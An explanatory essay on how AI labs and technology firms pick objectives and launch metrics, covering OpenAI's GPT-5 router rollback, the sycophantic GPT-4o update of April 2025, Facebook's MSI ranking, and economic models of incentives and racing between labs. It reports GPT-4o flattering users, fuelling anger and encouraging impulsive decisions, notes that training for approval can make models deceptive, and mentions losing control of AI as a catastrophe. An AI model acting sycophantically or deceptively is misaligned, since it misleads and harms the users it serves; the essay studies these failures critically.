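# Changing what AI labs and technology firms optimise, and how

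## How a company's objectives and methods get chosen

AI labs and technology firms decide how their products behave largely by choosing what to measure. A company's objective is whatever it sets a system, a team or itself to maximise, and its method is how it builds or trains a system to meet that objective. A social network might rank posts by how many clicks it expects each to get. A frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic) might train a chatbot to give the answers that human raters prefer. Such choices affect hundreds of millions of people who had no say in them. Researchers, employees, investors and governments have tried to change these choices, with very uneven results.

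Three terms recur in accounts of how these choices are made. An incentive is anything that makes one option more attractive than another to the person or company choosing, including money, rank, market share and legal risk. A taxi driver who earns by the kilometre has an incentive to take a longer route. A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of what one really wants. Schools want pupils to learn, for example, and they count exam marks. An externality is a harm or benefit of a choice that falls on others and so does not appear in the chooser's accounts, such as the sleep neighbours lose when a bar stays open late.

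### Five levels

The question of what a company optimises has at least five answers, and different people are responsible for each. Most of the examples here come from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, because journalists have described its inner workings more fully than any other lab's.

Research staff design the training reward, which is a score given to a model's outputs during training. The training program adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more frequent. The score often comes from people who rate or compare answers. The staff's aims are broader than any score. OpenAI sets out its aims in the Model Spec, a statement of how its models should behave, which it revised in August 2026 according to its *Model Release Notes*. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, points out that the mathematical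 objectives of training often capture only part of what developers intend. It adds that training too hard for human approval can make a model flattering or deceptive.

After training a model, a company uses launch metrics to decide whether to release it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes OpenAI's procedure, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers make many versions of an update. The handful that score best on tests of intelligence and safety go into an A/B test, in which the company randomly gives users one of two versions and compares their behaviour. Companies commonly compare engagement (activity such as clicks, likes, comments and time spent) and retention (the share of users still using the product after a given time). The product's managers then decide what to release. At OpenAI,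 a team responsible for the chatbot's tone also gives its opinion, but in April 2025 OpenAI released an update to the GPT-4o model despite that team's doubts, because users in the test had liked it and come back more often.

Retention had not always mattered at OpenAI. Nick Turley, now the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm to count how often people used the chatbot. Research colleagues asked why it would matter whether people used it.

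Product heads and line managers set team targets, on which promotion and pay may depend. In October 2025 Turley announced a "Code Orange" to all employees, with a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. It is not public whether anyone's bonus depended on that figure. Labs rarely publish their criteria for pay and promotion, which makes this the hardest level to study from outside. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring frontier AI companies, says managers' incentives probably favour short-term revenue growth over long-term safety. This is plausible, but pay contracts would be stronger evidence.

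The chief executive, finance chief, board and investors set the business goal. Writing from OpenAI's finance office, Friar (2026) describes a cycle in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* in which adoption brings revenue, which buys computing power, which produces better models, which bring more adoption. By her figures, annual recurring revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025. Palazzolo and Drew reported in *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Dip; Why Agents Are Hard to Evaluate* that OpenAI's leaders had also hoped to meet a target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and that the count had reached 910 million. A chief executive can reorder these goals in a day. *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3* recounts that on December 1, 2025, soon after Google released its Gemini 3 model, Sam Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to put off advertising in ChatGPT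 and improve the models.

Whoever allocates computing power and staff controls the research agenda, which determines which methods will exist in a few years. The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) cites ten current and former employees who said OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the models behind ChatGPT. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research, wanted to work on models that keep learning after training. His superiors repeatedly refused his requests for resources, and the dispute ended in a stand-off with the chief scientist, according to The American Bazaar, citing the Financial Times. He left in January 2026.

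### The ChatGPT router

One product change went through all of these levels within a few months. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 with a router, software that examined each ChatGPT question and sent it to either a fast, cheap model or a slower "reasoning" model, which works through intermediate steps before answering. In December it removed the router for free users and subscribers to its cheapest plan. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* gives the fullest account, based partly on WIRED's reporting.

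Nothing about the training had to change. The reasoning models still existed, and anyone could select them by hand, but few people do. By Altman's figures, under 1% of free users used a reasoning model before the router, and 7% did with it. A lab can spend heavily on training a careful model and then, by choosing a different default, leave most people using another one. Winning an argument about the reward signal would have achieved very little here.

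The router's effect on the number of daily active users seems to have decided the matter. One unnamed person familiar with the decision said that the router had lowered this number, because a reasoning model can take minutes over a hard question. OpenAI said that free users preferred the ordinary chat experience, and Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025) reports that the company also said users would have more control over which model they used. These explanations are compatible, since people who dislike waiting will both complain and come back less. The anonymous account also fits the team's target at the time, set out in a memo, of 5% more daily users by the new year. Under that target, a feature that reduced daily users was in trouble however good its answers were.

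The business goal favoured the same choice, because reasoning models cost more to run and free users pay no subscription. In research, meanwhile, The Hans India's *OpenAI Faces Senior Talent Exodus as Focus Shifts Sharply Toward ChatGPT* relayed that computing power and staff were going to ChatGPT's speed, personalisation and reliability. Tworek had led OpenAI's work on reasoning. No published account connects his departure with the router, and the two may have nothing in common except the company's wish to grow its main product.

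The router had faults of its own, so the metric was only partly to blame for its removal. Users had complained about it from the start, and Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had to repair faulty routing within days of the launch. Waiting three minutes for an answer is also a real inconvenience. But daily use reflects delays much better than it reflects the quality of answers. Everyone notices a delay, whereas most users do not know that ChatGPT contains models of different ability and so cannot tell when they have received the weaker answer.

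The router had also acquired a safety function. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Turley said that the company had begun testing a system that could move sensitive and emotional conversations to models designed to take extra care with them. Free users lost that too. OpenAI defended the change by saying that the new default model scored better on safety benchmarks, and it may have been the safer model overall. But Bengio and colleagues stress that benchmark results do not reliably predict behaviour in real use, so the scores alone cannot show whether the new model made up for the loss.

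### How well-meaning people optimise the wrong thing

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published four months before the router's withdrawal, says that the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also says that the company tracks whether people return, because returning shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". There is no need to doubt the company's sincerity, but retention is only a proxy for usefulness, and people also come back out of habit, loneliness or a taste for praise. When OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have been a symptom of distress rather than its cause, but in either case, counting return visits would classify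 those users as successes.

Part of the explanation is that people can settle a decision by citing a number, but usually not by voicing a misgiving. At OpenAI, the tone team sensed that something was off, while the product team had test results. Another part is the division of labour. The researcher who tunes a reward to user ratings, the manager with a growth target and the finance chief who must pay for data centres are each doing a defensible job and taking the others' goals as given, so together they can produce a result that none of them wants.

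OpenAI's safety and policy staff had been arguing about emotional dependence on chatbots since 2020, when the companion app Replika ran on the company's technology, so ignorance explains less of the company's later choices than one might expect. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". The company did act on what it learned. GPT-5 flattered users less and resisted delusional talk better, and outside psychiatrists who tested it judged it safer. But the October memo then described the new version's failure to connect with users as a problem to fix. If an improvement isn't written into a company's targets, any later decision based on those targets can undo it. Recruitment also pushes OpenAI towards engagement, since many of the thousands of people it hired as it grew came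 from companies whose business was keeping users on a screen.

### What the market leaves out

A company that fixed all of its internal measures would still operate in a market where it pays for some harms but not others. Economists call it a market failure when what is profitable for a company differs from what is best for society. Bengio and colleagues find several such failures in AI, and write that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace.

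Some harms are too diffuse to prompt complaints, such as a subtle error that is repeated across millions of answers but affects each reader only slightly. Others are delayed. If children who rely on chatbots develop weaker skills, the loss will show years later, after the company has replaced the product several times. Harm can also be hard to trace, because a bad answer inside another firm's app may be the fault of the model's developer, the app's builder, the firm that deployed it or the user, and outsiders rarely see the records needed to tell which. This is one reason Bengio and colleagues are unsure whether existing liability law is adequate.

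Many harms also fall on third parties. For example, when someone uses a product to make sexual imagery of a real person without consent, the victim may never have used that product and cannot punish the company by cancelling a subscription.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch between those most exposed to AI risks and those best placed to reduce them. They asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three anonymous rounds, with a chance to revise after seeing one another's reasons. The panel judged users and the general public the most vulnerable, but gave most of the responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The results are averaged opinions, though from a large panel, and don't measure any company's behaviour.

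Competition adds a trade-off between speed and safety. A company that delays a model for further testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival, and governments that regard AI as a strategic asset face a similar choice in competing with each other. Saeri and colleagues' experts rated competitive dynamics among the most severe of the 24 risks, at 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous capabilities. Bengio and colleagues say only that companies "may" face such trade-offs. Formal models of racing between developers do not establish how strong the pressure is, because their results depend on their assumptions. There is also little evidence so far on whether leading labs' voluntary safety measures hold up over time.

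### Where safety pays

Against all this stands the fact that customers dislike products that fail. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out how far that consideration reaches. In his model one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, for instance travel agencies that use it to answer customers. When the chatbot gives someone bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty. An agency's cost per unit of output is

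c = a + b / N^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the penalty for imperfect safety training, N is the effective amount of safety data, and β determines how quickly more data help. N equals k + (n + 1)^ρ, where k is the amount of data the agency has, n is the amount the provider has, and the exponent ρ reflects that the agency's data suit its task better.

An agency that raises k lowers its own costs and takes business from its rivals, so competition generally leads agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. The provider's safety work benefits every agency, but the provider recovers only part of that gain through the fees it negotiates, so it may spend too little. Frontier labs are in the provider's position whenever they sell their models to other businesses.

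The model covers everyday errors, not catastrophes. In it, an accident matters only to the extent that it damages a firm's reputation or brings a penalty, so a harm that nobody traces does not affect the firm, and the model does not address the market failures described above.

Within those limits the effect is probably real. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026) urges finance chiefs to judge AI by the work it completes instead of by active users, and to count the extra attempts and human checking that a cheaper model may require. This is a sales argument from a firm with expensive models to sell, but it also fairly describes a buyer who can see what unreliability costs, which the free user of a chatbot generally cannot. Reliability should be most profitable where customers bear the cost of failures. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, likewise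 holds that competition does not always reduce safety and that its effects must be established in each setting.

### The order of work

Anyone who wants to change an objective therefore has to start by finding out which objective prevails, because a better training reward achieves little while a launch metric overrides it. Next they have to identify the obstacle, which may be competition, cost, or that nobody has offered the product team a better metric. Then they have to propose an alternative and test it in a way that the company's own staff would accept. Finally, the change has to outlast the people who agreed to it. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that OpenAI's second-in-command left in July 2026, and that its heads of safety and of ethics announced their departures within the same week in August. Staff pressure, boards and owners, public commitments,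 agreements among competitors, and law can hold a company to a decision after such turnover.

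## Finding out what a company actually optimises

A company's stated goal is what it says it wants, and its working goal is whatever prevails when two of its goals conflict. Most of the time nobody can tell the two apart. A good search result helps the user, brings them back and earns money, so any of these could be the real aim. In an essay on how social networks rank posts, Cunningham describes the same difficulty inside companies. Most ranking changes move engagement and retention in the same direction, so it is hard to tell which of them is decisive. An outsider therefore has to look for a conflict, in four steps:

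1. List the stated goals. Mission statements, launch announcements, executives' posts and behaviour policies such as OpenAI's Model Spec all contain them.
2. Find the metric that decides launches. Some test results can stop a release, while staff merely take note of others. Earnings reports also give a hint, since most listed platforms publish only one non-financial figure each quarter, the number of active users.
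3. Find an occasion when the metrics favoured a product and the company's own experts had doubts about it.
4. See which side prevailed, who decided, and whether the company changed its procedure afterwards.

A single occasion may only reflect a bad week, so it helps to look for more than one. OpenAI and Facebook have both left enough evidence for an outsider to follow the whole procedure.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

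In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably sycophantic, pleasing users at the expense of helping them. It flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. A week later the company published a post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Willison (2025), in a commentary with the same title, had found the company's first explanation thin but compared this one to a good engineering report on a system failure.

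OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy, but its launch procedure did not clearly reflect that goal. OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, safety tests, a small A/B test, and "vibe checks", its name for hands-on sessions in which experienced staff talked to the model. It says the safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users. It used tests for faults such as deception mainly to track progress. No launch test measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

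The fault arose in training. OpenAI trains its chatbots partly by reinforcement learning, using several scores called reward signals. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

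An invented example shows how this can happen even if nobody at the company wants flattery. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.5 on thumbs, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The total reward is the primary score plus the thumbs score multiplied by a weight, w:

candid answer: 0.8 + 0.5w

flattering answer: 0.6 + 0.9w

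Without the thumbs signal, the candid answer leads by 0.2. Its lead shrinks as the thumbs weight w rises, and once w exceeds 0.5 the flattering answer scores higher, so training makes flattery more frequent. Weakening the primary reward has the same effect. When w is 0.4, the candid answer still wins, by 1.00 to 0.96. But if other changes cut the primary reward's weight from 1 to 0.7, the flattering answer wins by 0.78 to 0.76, even with w unchanged. Testing each change separately would miss this. OpenAI has not published its real weights.

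The finished update did well in the automated tests and the A/B test, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI said it launched the update "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". The release began on April 24 and finished on April 25. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model before a conversation) to limit the damage. On April 28 it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

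In this case, OpenAI gave short-term user approval more weight than a written policy and the judgement of the people who knew that policy best. OpenAI has said the decision was wrong.

In explaining the decision, however, the post-mortem mentions only that users liked the model, even though it lists "usage patterns" among the things that A/B tests measure. The journalists Hill and Valentino-DeVries later found that users also came back more often, and that by the time of the decision the rate of daily or weekly return had become an important yardstick for the product team.

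The two accounts also differ on what the experts noticed. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. Both could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests, but someone who read only the post-mortem would think the warning was vaguer than it was.

OpenAI described the version it restored as more balanced, but Altman had written publicly that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and these included the restored version, from late March. OpenAI kept that version because it did not want to lose gains in maths, science and coding.

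The post-mortem suggests that a new signal disrupted an otherwise sound system for a few days. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* quotes a press report that points to an older cause. According to people involved in the training, GPT-4o had learned from users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. Prerelease versions trained heavily on these choices barely improved on internal tests of science or reasoning. But users liked the model, so engineers kept relying on such signals in later updates despite warnings from some colleagues. The sources are unnamed and their account is second-hand, though it fits Altman's remark. If they are right, OpenAI had been optimising for user approval for some time before the April update pushed it far enough for the public to notice.

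### What OpenAI has changed since

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction should catch flattery that users tire of, but it still measures whether they are pleased. OpenAI went further in its fuller post-mortem, promising to add sycophancy tests and to treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good.

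OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company changed the reward when training GPT-5, grading answers for sycophancy and using the grade as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests on real conversations, sycophantic answers became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The results from real conversations are more persuasive, because a model trained against a sycophancy score should do well on a sycophancy test. However, OpenAI still chose the definition of sycophancy, and for real conversations it reported how far the rate had fallen but not the rate itself.

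In October 2025 OpenAI reported a further update to GPT-5, made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts. It said the update had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%, again based on its own measurements against a standard it had set.

It is much harder to verify that OpenAI has changed how it decides on launches. The best evidence would be a case in which OpenAI held a model back because expert testers objected, despite good A/B results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new alignment tests that can block a model even from internal use. But OpenAI adopted them because of Astra's hacking abilities, so they do not show what OpenAI would do with a charming model that flatters people.

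### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed would favour interaction between friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passive viewing was worse for people's well-being, and said he expected time spent on Facebook to fall.

Leaked documents revealed another motive. Hagey and Horwitz reported in the Wall Street Journal (*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*, 2021) that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and that staff feared users might eventually leave. Metz, who saw internal documents for CNN, found that the company drew up its plan quickly that December. The public reason may still have been sincere. In a training video, one employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies, and also said that people would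 probably leave an app that was bad for them.

Facebook measured success with a points system called MSI, for "meaningful social interactions":

| User's action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before multipliers, a post with ten substantial comments earned 300 points, as much as a post with 300 likes. A post could earn as many points from ten people insulting one another as from ten people offering condolences. An angry emoji counted for five likes because Facebook treated any reaction emoji as a sign that a post had made a stronger emotional impression than a like would show (Nieman Lab, 2021).

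In Facebook's surveys during the summer of 2018, many users said that their feeds had got worse. Internal analyses found that misinformation, abuse and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, which the new ranking favoured. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that, because of the new ranking, one Polish party's social media team had raised its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%, by the team's own estimate. Parties in Spain said that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement.

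The complaints from outside deserve some caution. Political parties have reason to blame an algorithm for their own nastiness. Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, told Facebook that the ranking rewarded divisive posts, but BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018, which may have given him a motive to complain. The analysis of reshares is stronger evidence, since Facebook's own data scientists had the data and no obvious reason to embarrass their employer. They also recorded benefits, finding that posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy and more meaningful to users.

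The change worked by the company's main measures. Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed, and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly rose in tests. The sacrifice he made was real, but time spent mattered less to the business. Cunningham writes that platforms' leaders care most about long-run retention and would give up a good deal of engagement to increase it.

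Data scientists had traced part of the problem to "downstream MSI", a boost for posts that seemed likely to draw comments or shares as they passed along a chain of reshares. In early tests, reducing the boost for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such problems, then proposed to Zuckerberg extending the change to other content. She wrote in a memo that he was open to testing this, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

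Outsiders rarely see a company's working goal stated this plainly, although the wording is from Stepanov's summary of a meeting. Facebook had introduced MSI as a proxy for healthier use, but two years later a proposal to make the feed healthier could go ahead only if it did not materially reduce MSI.

Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, told journalists that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions. That is surely true, but the researchers had made a smaller claim. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimisation and that Facebook had a team to limit the damage. This is a better answer, but Zuckerberg had resisted some of that team's proposals because he feared they would reduce engagement. Another spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said in a statement carried by Canal Meio that the company had tested several versions before launch and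 kept refining the formula.

Facebook did change the formula. By September 2020 a reaction emoji was worth between 0 and 2 points, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Backstrom explained that for such sensitive subjects the drawbacks of engagement metrics outweighed the benefits. MSI was thus a strong constraint for several years, but it could be changed. Only experiments with alternative feeds can show how much the ranking altered what users saw or believed.

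### How far to trust each kind of evidence

Post-mortems are most reliable on technical causes, because engineers need to understand a fault to repair it. They are less reliable on motives, and companies rarely write them unless the public has already noticed a failure. Interviews with staff can reveal what post-mortems leave out, as they did with the daily-return metric at OpenAI.

Leaked documents tend to be franker than public statements, since employees wrote them for colleagues. But leakers and journalists choose which ones the public sees, and a memo raising concerns may reflect one analyst's view rather than the company's. Gizmodo described Facebook's leaked ranking papers as "unfiltered, if fragmented". Employees can also disguise their aims in internal documents. Cunningham says that News Feed engineers in 2020 had instructions to avoid words such as "trust" and "quality" and to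 speak only of user preferences. A reader of their papers could conclude that the company cared only about what users wanted, even though some staff were trying to reduce hate speech and preferred not to say so.

Court exhibits have an advantage over leaks because a company must hand over all relevant documents, even damaging ones, and lawyers can question their writers under oath. Each side still picks the passages that help its case, and a settlement may keep the rest private. OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits by November 2025, so its launch decisions may eventually be much better documented.

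A system card, the safety report that a lab publishes with a new model, gives precise figures for tests that the lab chose and usually marked itself. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that scores from different cards are generally not comparable, because its tests and graders change. It also corrected some of Astra's health scores within three weeks because it had set up the tests wrongly.

A card can still show which poor results are not enough to stop a launch. OpenAI reported that GPT-5's main model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on tests of threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content, but released it anyway. Its reasons included a manual review, which found that the sexual material was of low severity.

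Job targets are the closest to daily behaviour, but they seldom become public except through leaks such as the "Code Orange" memo. Cunningham points out that teams often have short-term engagement targets even where leaders care more about long-run retention, mainly because short-term engagement is easier to measure. A team's target therefore shows what that team will do, but may be a poorer guide to what the chief executive wants.

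There is reason to doubt that a company actually pursues a stated goal if it has no measure of it, if a poor result on that measure cannot stop a launch, if it approves improvements only when another number does not fall, or if it acts only after bad publicity. At OpenAI, for example, safety researchers suggested encouraging people in very long ChatGPT sessions to take a break, but were unsure how hard to press the product team. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the idea lapsed until accounts of severe harm emerged months later. Some colleagues had also thought the supporting study was too small, so commercial reluctance may not be the whole explanation.

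How much a company gave up also matters. OpenAI decided to retire GPT-4o partly because it had trouble containing the model's potential for harm, according to a Wall Street Journal report in To Vima. By then only 0.1% of users, possibly hundreds of thousands of people, still chose the model each day, and all of them were paying subscribers. Retiring a model with so small a share of users reveals little about what OpenAI would do if safety concerns threatened a popular product.

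### Why targets crowd out unmeasured work

A company can neglect a goal even when everyone involved sincerely holds it. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained one reason in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). When an employee has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them, stronger rewards for the measured tasks can draw effort away from the rest.

Suppose an engineer divides her effort between raising daily use, a, and looking for harms that no metric captures, b. Each task becomes more tiring the more she does of the other, so her effort costs her

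½(a² + b²) + 0.5ab

She receives w for each unit of a. Nobody pays her for b, but she cares about users, and each unit gives her satisfaction worth 1. She will increase each kind of effort until one more unit costs as much as it brings:

w = a + 0.5b

1 = b + 0.5a

Solving the two equations gives a = (4w − 2)/3 and b = (4 − 2w)/3. If w is 1, she puts 0.67 into each task. If the company raises w to 1.6, a rises to 1.47 and b falls to 0.27. When w reaches 2, she stops looking for harms. She still cares about users as much as before, but the measured work now takes up the effort she would have spent on them.

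The company's figures would show only an improvement, because they record the 0.8 rise in daily-use work (a) but not the 0.4 fall in other work (b). Even before counting the extra pay, the company is worse off if a unit of b is worth more than two units of a. This is quite possible when b includes noticing that a chatbot is encouraging delusions.

The result depends on the term 0.5ab, which makes the tasks compete for effort. Without it, b would stay at 1 whatever the engineer was paid. If one task made the other easier, a higher w would increase b. Tasks probably do compete when people have full working weeks and deadlines, but this is an assumption. We can't confirm it from the OpenAI and Facebook cases because neither company's pay rules are public.

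Under this model, a company should be wary of tying large bonuses or promotion to growth in any job that also includes looking for harm. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a fixed salary can be better even when an employer could measure part of the work well. If the company still raises w to 1.6, it can keep b at 0.67 by raising the reward for b from 1 to 1.3. It has no measure of b, so it would have to rely on judgement. For instance, a promotion panel could give credit for a well-argued objection to a launch, even if the objection turned out to be mistaken.

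The company could instead give the two tasks to different people, which Holmström and Milgrom also recommended in some circumstances. This protects the effort but doesn't guarantee that it will influence decisions. OpenAI had a separate team for the chatbot's tone and launched the update anyway. A team like that needs the power to delay a release, or at least to require written reasons from anyone who overrules it.

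Longer-term targets help with some problems. Cunningham reports that demoting clickbait and similar material usually lowered engagement at first but often raised long-run retention. A team judged on retention over a year therefore has a reason to do such work that a team judged on this month's clicks lacks. But Cunningham also finds that reducing abuse, hate speech and other sensitive content often hurts retention, so even a long-term growth target would discourage that work.

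Turning b into another numerical target leaves out whatever the new number fails to capture, a problem benchmark scores also have. Anyone negotiating over targets should therefore ask how much pay and promotion depend on each one, and who can overrule the result. If the criteria are secret, employees can still look at whom the company promoted in the last round, and for what.

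## Working out whether competition blocks the change

Once someone knows which objective prevails at a company, they need to work out what would happen if the company changed it alone. The change may pay for itself, because customers prefer the result or costly failures become rarer, in which case the task is to persuade the right manager. But if rivals would take customers or a technical lead from whichever company changes first, a manager can accept every argument for the change and still refuse to make it, so several companies have to make it together.

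Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman applied this idea to AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, developers each decide once how to trade safety against speed, and the value of finishing first can lead them to sacrifice safety. In an invented example, two labs compete for a prize worth 100. A careful lab adds nothing to the risk of a disaster that would destroy the prize, while a hasty lab adds 10 percentage points. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning and expects 50. If only one is hasty, it wins 70% of the time and expects 63 (100 × 0.7 × 0.9), which leaves 27 for the other. If both are hasty, each expects 40. Each lab does better by being hasty whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both were careful.

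If haste instead raised a lab's chance of winning to only 55%, a hasty lab would expect 49.5 against a careful rival, and care would be the better choice. Anyone who says that competition rules out a change should therefore be able to estimate how much being first is worth and how much danger haste adds.

### The pressure on a racing lab

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts such quantities into a model of three frontier labs during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable, and keeps that share throughout. Safety research gets 5% and customers get the rest.

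A lab with a higher research share reaches the end of the period sooner, which improves its chance of winning a prize that represents commercial leadership. A year's lead over two level rivals raises that chance from 33% to 55%, so an early lab can still lose. Labs that don't win the prize still keep a business of some value.

Faster development also adds danger. A catastrophe at any one lab, such as losing control of its AI, wipes out what all the labs stood to gain. Slower development can lower the risk because safety research continues in the meantime, and its results protect against every later model. But delay also means longer exposure to the models that already exist, so it does not always help.

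Gan calls the net benefit of delay the value of a month, V. It is the amount by which cumulative hazard falls if the labs arrive one month later. Cumulative hazard is the monthly danger added up over time: 1% a month for a year comes to 0.12, or about an 11% chance of catastrophe. In Gan's main scenario V is higher the faster the labs are going, and they speed up until going faster no longer pays. For labs racing one another, that happens when

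V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

- N is the number of labs.
- r is the monthly discount rate, or how much less a payoff is worth for coming a month later.
- κ (kappa) measures how much the prize depends on arriving early. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ.
- π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The remainder is the business they keep whether or not they win.

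Gan sets N at 3, r at 0.25% a month, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5. Suppose one of three evenly matched labs arrives a month earlier. Its payoff is worth 0.25% more because it comes sooner. Its chance of winning also rises by about 1.7 percentage points (κ × 1/3 × 2/3), and since the prize is worth one and a half times what each lab expects in total, this adds another 2.5%. The lab weighs this total gain of 2.75% against the extra hazard, but it does only a third of the industry's research, so its haste adds only V/3. It stops speeding up when V/3 equals 2.75%, which means V is 8.25% a month. The formula gives the same total, with 0.75% from Nr and 7.5% from κ(N − 1)π.

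Now suppose a common rule binds all the labs. They speed up or slow down together, so none gains on the others, and the only reason left to hurry is the 0.25% from discounting. They should accept a further month's delay whenever it lowers cumulative hazard by more than that. A delay that lowers it by 5% a month would therefore suit the three labs jointly but none of them separately, which is what it means for competition to block a change.

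The effect on the outcome is very large, as Gan's results show:

| Situation | Research share | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, prize unaffected by speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
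| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

A research share of 0.06%, which is close to a complete halt, would maximise the labs' joint payoff. That calculation leaves out what customers would lose by waiting and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

### Prize or shared danger

The race leads to different results from the common rule for two reasons. The first is that labs are competing for the prize. The second is the hazard externality, since a lab that hurries endangers its rivals' stakes as well as its own but counts only its own. Which of these matters more affects whether a reformer should weaken the contest (say, by making it easier for customers to switch) or make each lab answer for all the danger it creates.

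The contest accounts for about 94% of the gap between 8.3% and 0.25%. Its share of the difference in risk depends on whether the contest or the externality is removed first. Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap to the common rule. Removing the externality first, so that each lab counts all the hazard from its own research but still wants the prize, cuts the chance to 33%. Removing the contest after that closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's average share across the two orders is about 65%.

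The order matters because the forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much weight to every gain from speed, including its better odds of winning. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap when it goes first and 20% when it goes second. The average is 44%, so the externality is the larger cause at this lower level of danger.

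Adding labs intensifies the race. The value of V at which a lab stops speeding up is 5.0% a month with two labs, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four, because each extra lab is another competitor to beat and shrinks each lab's share of the total hazard. This assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each new lab instead brings its own fixed hazard, labs may respond to a newcomer by putting less into research, though total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

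### Where Gan's numbers come from

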